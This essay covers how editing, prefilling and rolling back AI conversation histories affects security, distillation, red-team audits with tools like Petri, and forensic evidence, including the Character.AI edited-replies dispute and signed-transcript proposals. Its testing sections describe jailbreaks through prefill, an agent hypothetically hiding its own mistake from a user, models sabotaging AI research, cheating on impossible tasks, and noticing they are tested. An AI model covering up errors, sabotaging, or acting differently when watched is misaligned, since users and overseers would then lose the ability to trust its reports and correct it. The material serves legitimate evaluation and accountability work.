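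This can remove a lot of reasoning. Suppose an agent has replied 60 times, with one thinking block each time, and the hidden instruction arrived just before the tenth reply. Deleting the instruction means deleting every thinking block from the tenth reply onward, or 51 of the 60. The agent keeps its visible messages but loses most of its record of why it did things, much as Claude Code did because of the bug in March. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can also make the model write considerably more tokens, which the developer pays for.

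But deleting that reasoning may still be right. A block written after a hidden instruction may repeat the instruction or contain a plan based on it, and the developer can't read the block to check. A rule that removed only the web page could leave the bad plan in a record that looks clean. Likewise, a password that Claude mentioned in its reasoning would remain there if only the original were deleted.

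So the loss comes mostly from encryption. If developers could read the blocks, they could remove only those that mention the deleted text, but then distillers could read the blocks too. A provider could avoid this conflict by checking the blocks itself and reporting which ones mention the deleted text.

Developers can also lose a model's reasoning when they switch models. In general, newer Claude models can read reasoning blocks from older ones, but older models can't read blocks from newer ones, partly because Anthropic doesn't want reasoning to move from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. When a classifier stops a request and another model takes over, the replacement never receives the first model's reasoning. The original model can read its blocks again if the developer keeps sending the full history.

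Editing an early turn was already expensive for developers before Anthropic restricted it. Providers save the results of processing text and charge less when the same text is sent again unchanged. On Fable 5.1, new input costs $10 per million tokens and saved input costs $0.25. Resending a history of 100,000 tokens therefore costs $1.00 if the model must process it all again and 2.5 cents if it is unchanged, not counting the initial charge for saving it.

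Anthropic handles the thinking blocks for people who use Claude's own apps. Developers have to handle the blocks themselves, as does anyone who depends on software that its developer no longer maintains.

### What limits achieve when open models remain editable

None of these restrictions applies to someone running an open-weight model on their own computer. Russinovich and Salem suggest that developers could redesign a model to accept only signed histories, but it is hard to see how this would work on a private machine. The key would have to be on that machine for the model to sign its own replies, and the machine's owner could use the key to sign forged ones. The owner could also retrain the model to ignore signatures.

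Limits on hosted models therefore add protection only against misuse that open-weight models can't assist equally well. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hosted model could help with 100 dangerous tasks and the best open-weight model could help just as well with 90 of them. Blocking prefill on the hosted model could add protection for at most ten tasks, or six if other jailbreaks worked for four of those ten. That number would fall towards zero as open-weight models caught up, unless the hosted model also improved.

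The best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones, so restrictions on hosted models give temporary protection against misuse of any particular ability. That may be worthwhile for the most dangerous abilities, because a few months could give defenders time to prepare. The restrictions are much less useful for tasks that an open model has been able to do for a year.

Distillation can shorten the delay before dangerous abilities reach open-weight models. If people can copy a hosted model's reasoning into an open-weight model, they get some of its abilities with full control of the context and no provider monitoring its use. Preserved thinking does little to stop a jailbreak on Claude, but it could keep dangerous abilities behind a provider's safeguards for longer if it slows distillation. Whether it does is unknown, since distillers can still train on Claude's ordinary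 answers.

Restrictions can also push honest developers towards open-weight models, where the provider's classifiers and account bans no longer cover them or the people who use what they build. The O'Reilly essay warns that companies may lose customers this way, and proposes a separate, more advanced interface for developers who need prefill and similar tools. Classifiers could screen those requests as they already screen others.

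## What do outside testers and incident investigators need?

People who test AI models for dangerous behaviour could also use such an interface, because they often place a model in a difficult situation to see what it does next. But investigators looking into a harmful conversation have to find out what the model wrote when nobody had changed its words, and the controls useful to testers make that harder.

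### Starting a test at the moment that matters

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the cook's email agent admits its mistakes. In this example, with invented figures, the agent sends invitations with the wrong date in 1 session out of 1,000 and hides the error in a tenth of those cases. The tester would need about 10,000 ordinary sessions to see one hidden error. If the tester instead writes the wrong invitation into the agent's history and lets the agent continue, ten sessions should be enough on average.

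This shortcut measures only the last part of the equation:

P(cover-up) = P(mistake) × P(cover-up, if there is a mistake)

If the mistake happens in 1 in 1,000 real sessions, a cover-up rate of 10% in the test would mean a cover-up in 1 in 10,000 real sessions. The tester needs unedited sessions to learn how often the mistake happens.

Branching also lets testers look for causes. They could run 200 continuations from the same wrong invitation, making the cook sound angry in 100 and relaxed in the other 100. If the agent hides the error from the angry cook 30 times and from the relaxed one 10 times, the cook's tone probably explains the difference, because nothing else in the context changed.

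Researchers use the same approach to test for serious misconduct. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a misalignment-continuation evaluation, in which researchers give a model a transcript where it has already begun the misconduct and check whether it carries on. The model may stop only because it can tell that the misconduct wasn't its own, and a developer could then conclude that it is better behaved than it is. When the researchers asked afterwards, several recent models correctly said they had not written the earlier turns. It is hard to check whether this awareness is why a model stops, because researchers would need transcripts of serious misconduct that the model really had written, and those are difficult to obtain.

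Anthropic partly avoids invented histories by starting from real ones. Its audit of Claude Sonnet 5 included continuations of real sessions that had led to destructive or reckless actions. Another 86 scenarios began with real sessions that a screening system had flagged as good opportunities for a model to undermine Anthropic or its safety work. These are probably more convincing than invented transcripts, though earlier turns may still come from a different model.

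### How Petri uses rollback

Petri is a free tool that automates this kind of testing. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

A Petri test starts with a short description of a scenario. An auditor model invents a user, writes a system prompt and talks to the model being tested (the target). The auditor can also make up tools and their results, roll the conversation back or, where the target's provider allows it, supply a prefill. A judge model then scores the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool comes with more than 170 scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions, each scored from 1 to 10.

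In one scenario, the auditor plays somebody near the start of a manic episode who wants support for destructive plans. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) quotes the scenario's instructions, which tell the auditor to "use retry liberally when it declines or is lukewarm." The auditor is therefore searching for a failure. If the target goes along with the plans in 5% of independent tries, an auditor that makes ten tries has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one failure. Both numbers are useful, but the 40% is not the rate at which the model fails real users.

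Rollback also leaves several versions of the conversation, and someone has to choose which one to score. *Improving Evaluation Realism* removed the auditor's rollback tools for some of its tests to avoid this choice, but then had to leave out scenarios that needed several branches.

Anthropic's own audits have the same feature. One investigation of Sonnet 5 could contain dozens of separate conversations. Anthropic asked another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to review a draft of the assessment. According to the review, most of the behaviours the audit flagged had to be elicited with adversarial prompts. These failures still matter because real users can be adversarial too, but anyone who publishes an alarming transcript from an audit should say how many branches the auditor tried and which turns it wrote for the target.

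### What only the provider can test

Outsiders can roll back a conversation through a programming interface without permission by sending a shorter list of turns. On most services they can also still write complete replies for the model. They have mainly lost prefill, the ability to write the start of a reply and have the model continue it. Petri's current version leaves rollback on by default but prefill off. Meridian Labs explains that this is because many frontier models no longer allow prefill.

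Outsiders can therefore test whether a new Claude model carries on after a harmful turn, but not whether it can stop halfway through a harmful sentence. Anthropic can run the second test, but if it reports that a model recovers well, nobody else can repeat the test with harsher scenarios or compare the result with a competitor's model under the same conditions. Outsiders can study recovery in open-weight models, but a result for Kimi or Qwen may not hold for Claude.

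Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the tool's results as neutral. Testers who use Petri still need access to a model, however, and Meridian Labs warns that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, since a tester's traffic can look much like an attacker's.

Outsiders may also get different results because they know less. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri auditors different material, such as a codebase or transcripts of the target on a related benchmark, and measured how the scores changed. It covered three behaviours in coding agents: following harmful instructions mixed in with ordinary tasks, cheating on impossible tasks, and supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user. It found that the results could be sensitive to the material the auditor had. Anthropic's auditor has a large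 reference library, and some of its sessions include copies of the company's internal code. If Anthropic and an outside group score the same model differently, this material could explain some of the gap.

The same problem makes it harder for outsiders to run realistic tests. Models often detect that they are being tested, so Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish that can use a product's real system prompt and surrounding software. Outsiders can make full use of Dish only if the company shares that prompt and software. Insiders haven't solved the detection problem either. In 6% of runs of Anthropic's most realistic test of misalignment and misuse, Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test.

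### What access outside testers had in 2026

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the replies, and may also get the model's raw reasoning or a version without safety training. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and lets testers retrain the model on their own data. White-box access lets them examine and change the model's internal calculations.

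Most outside testers got black-box access for only a short time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The AI Security Institute and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, testers can look for obvious weaknesses with existing tools but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Sonnet 5 itself, though it credited outside groups with running some.

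Charnock and colleagues' list of access methods ranges from early versions of a model to its safety filters, but it doesn't mention prefill. When they compiled the list in January 2026, Anthropic had not yet withdrawn prefill from its new models, so testers could still get it as ordinary customers. An agreement that provides for black-box access could now give testers less control over the context than any paying developer had a year earlier.

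Restoring prefill for approved testers should be fairly easy, because Anthropic already uses it internally and wouldn't have to release the model's parameters. The company would still take some risk, since a tester could leak a method that works or use prefill to extract reasoning for distillation. Charnock and colleagues recommend safeguards from other industries that would suit this case, including accounts that expire automatically and records of everything the tester does. These would let a provider offer prefill to a few dozen people without offering it to everyone.

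### Why a screenshot proves little

An investigator usually begins with whatever a user or relative has saved. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *VCT* that this is weak evidence because people can easily forge a screenshot or edit exported text, and a share link often shows the company's current server copy, which may have changed since the conversation.

Even a genuine screenshot can mislead. Suppose the cook posts a picture of the chatbot saying that soup is safe after a night on the counter. The picture wouldn't show whether the cook had pressed retry fifty times to get that reply or had earlier asked the chatbot to play a careless chef. It also wouldn't show whether a stored memory or hidden instruction had influenced the reply.

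These records already matter in court. Xing and colleagues cite the criminal case *United States v. Rinderknecht*, in which an affidavit used the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of intent. They also cite lawsuits in which families submitted whole conversations as evidence that a chatbot was defective. An altered transcript could therefore help convict an innocent person. It could also get a company blamed for words its model never wrote, or help the company escape blame for its model's real output.

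### The edited messages in the Character.AI case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where people talk to fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer and Google. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexual and emotional relationship and encouraged him to take his life.

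Character.AI responded that Setzer had written some of the chatbot's messages himself. CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death* quotes Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, as saying that Setzer had changed several replies, including the most sexually graphic ones, "to make them explicit." In the statement CBS News quoted, Ruoti didn't say that Setzer had changed the chatbot's final messages.

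The company made this claim, but the claim has not been confirmed. It came from the company's own investigation, while the company was a defendant. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) quotes several of the conversations, but the judge made no finding about who wrote the messages. She was deciding whether to dismiss the case and had to treat Garcia's allegations as true. In January 2026, the two sides agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no trial tested the claim.

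Even if the claim is correct, an investigator would need to know more. An edited reply stays in the context, so it may have made some of the later, unedited replies more explicit. But the chatbot may already have been writing sexual messages before the 14-year-old changed anything. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to see the original replies, the edits and the order in which they occurred. The edits also don't excuse the company from answering whether a 14-year-old should be allowed to rewrite a chatbot's messages at all.

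Edits came up again in December 2024, when two Texas families sued Character.AI. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024) reports that the company put an "edited" label on replies that users had changed, and that the families' lawyers said none of the chats they cited had been edited. Such a label lets both sides check whether a user changed a reply. The report appeared ten months after Setzer's death, so it doesn't establish whether the label existed when he used the app.

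Character.AI later limited the editing of chatbot replies when it introduced a separate model for teenagers, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. Internet Matters, an online-safety organisation, reports that the company has since stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with chatbots. Character.AI also removed characters that broke its rules, and users lost access to their chats with them. These removals may protect people from harmful characters, but they can also leave parents unable to see what the characters wrote.

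### What each kind of record can prove

A company could make such disputes easier to settle by keeping the original of any reply that a user edits, marking the edit on the screen, signing exported conversations or keeping detailed logs.

| Remedy | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain | Cost to privacy and deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained originals | What the model wrote before the edit | What hidden instructions the model received, and whether the company's copy is genuine | Text that a user edited out, such as a friend's name, still exists |
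| Visible edit marks | That someone changed the reply | What the reply said before. Someone could also crop the mark out of a screenshot | Very little, though anyone who sees the chat learns that the user edited it |
| Signed exports | That the exported text matches what the company signed | What the user left out, and any context the export doesn't cover | The user can't convincingly deny having written a message, even after deleting it |
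| Provider logs | Everything the model received, including retries and discarded branches, if the company recorded it | Whether the company changed or left out anything | The company holds people's most private conversations, which employees, hackers or opposing lawyers might obtain |

A signed export has to cope with branching and deletion, which an ordinary signature on a finished document doesn't. The system that Xing and colleagues designed, VCT, does this with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, much like the signatures in the earlier soup example but calculated without a secret key. In the soup conversation, each question and reply gets a fingerprint that includes the previous one:

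h₁ = Hash(soup request, recipe, model settings, time)

h₂ = Hash(h₁, dairy question, oat-milk reply, model settings, time)

If the cook goes back to the recipe and asks for a spicier version, the new branch starts from h₁ as well:

h₃ = Hash(h₁, request for spice, spicy recipe, model settings, time)

VCT combines the latest fingerprint of each branch, h₂ and h₃, into one fingerprint for the conversation, C. It then combines the fingerprints of all the cook's conversations into one for the account, which the cook's software and the company both sign. If the company later changed "oat milk" to "coconut milk", h₂, C and the account fingerprint would all change, so the altered record would no longer match the signed fingerprint. The cook's phone and laptop can also compare signed fingerprints to detect whether the company has shown them different histories.

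The system needs very little computing power. Most operations in the prototype took a few milliseconds or less, and the security data added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text. But the system hasn't been tried on a large chatbot service, and it would work only if companies agreed to sign.

A validly signed conversation could still mislead an investigator. When someone shares selected turns, VCT builds and signs a new chain containing only those turns, so the recipient can tell that the words are genuine but not what came before them. The fingerprint covers the user's message, the reply, the model's settings and uploaded files, but Xing and colleagues don't list the system prompt or stored memories among its contents. A signed export for investigators should include these, or at least a fingerprint of them that the company could later match to its logs.

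Deletion is harder to reconcile with proof. When the cook deletes the conversation, VCT replaces C with a new fingerprint:

Deleted conversation = Hash("deleted", C, time of deletion)

Nobody can read the soup conversation from this number, but the number shows that the conversation existed and when the cook deleted it. Somebody who had kept a complete copy could also use it to help prove that the copy was genuine. That would be welcome if a company had deleted evidence of its own mistake, but much less so to someone who had told a chatbot about an affair, deleted the chat and found that a former partner had saved it. Some private messaging systems are designed to let people deny what they wrote, but VCT does not offer that protection.

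### How much should companies keep?

For everyday use, the best tradeoff is to visibly mark edited replies and keep the originals. If the cook changes "oat milk" to "coconut milk", the app can mark the reply as edited and let the cook open the original. When the cook deletes the conversation, the app can delete both versions.

People who edit a chat to remove a password or someone's name need a different button that permanently deletes the words and leaves a note that the user removed something. An investigator would then know that the record was incomplete, and the company wouldn't have to keep the password.

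Detailed logs need a time limit, and any limit will miss some cases. According to Garcia's complaint, Setzer used Character.AI for more than ten months, so logs deleted after 30 days would have covered less than a tenth of that time. Keeping every log for a year would cover most cases of this kind, but it would also store the private conversations of millions of people who will never be involved in one. It would be better to delete logs quickly by default but preserve them once a user, a relative or a court reports serious harm. European privacy law already allows for this, since people's right to have their data erased has an exception for legal claims.

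People outside the company should also be able to check those logs. In the Florida case, the public had only the company's word that the user had rewritten the replies. If the company had given the user's device a signed fingerprint of each original reply at the time, an independent expert could have checked the company's copies against those fingerprints.

If investigators have a trustworthy record, they can use the testers' methods on a copy of it. They could return to the point just before an edited reply, restore the original and run the conversation forward 100 times, then do the same with the edit in place. If the model became harmful about equally often in both sets of runs, the edit probably made little difference. If it became harmful only with the edit, that would support the company's account of the cause, though not necessarily its decision to allow the edit. This works only if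 the company has kept the old model, because a newer one may respond differently to the same conversation.
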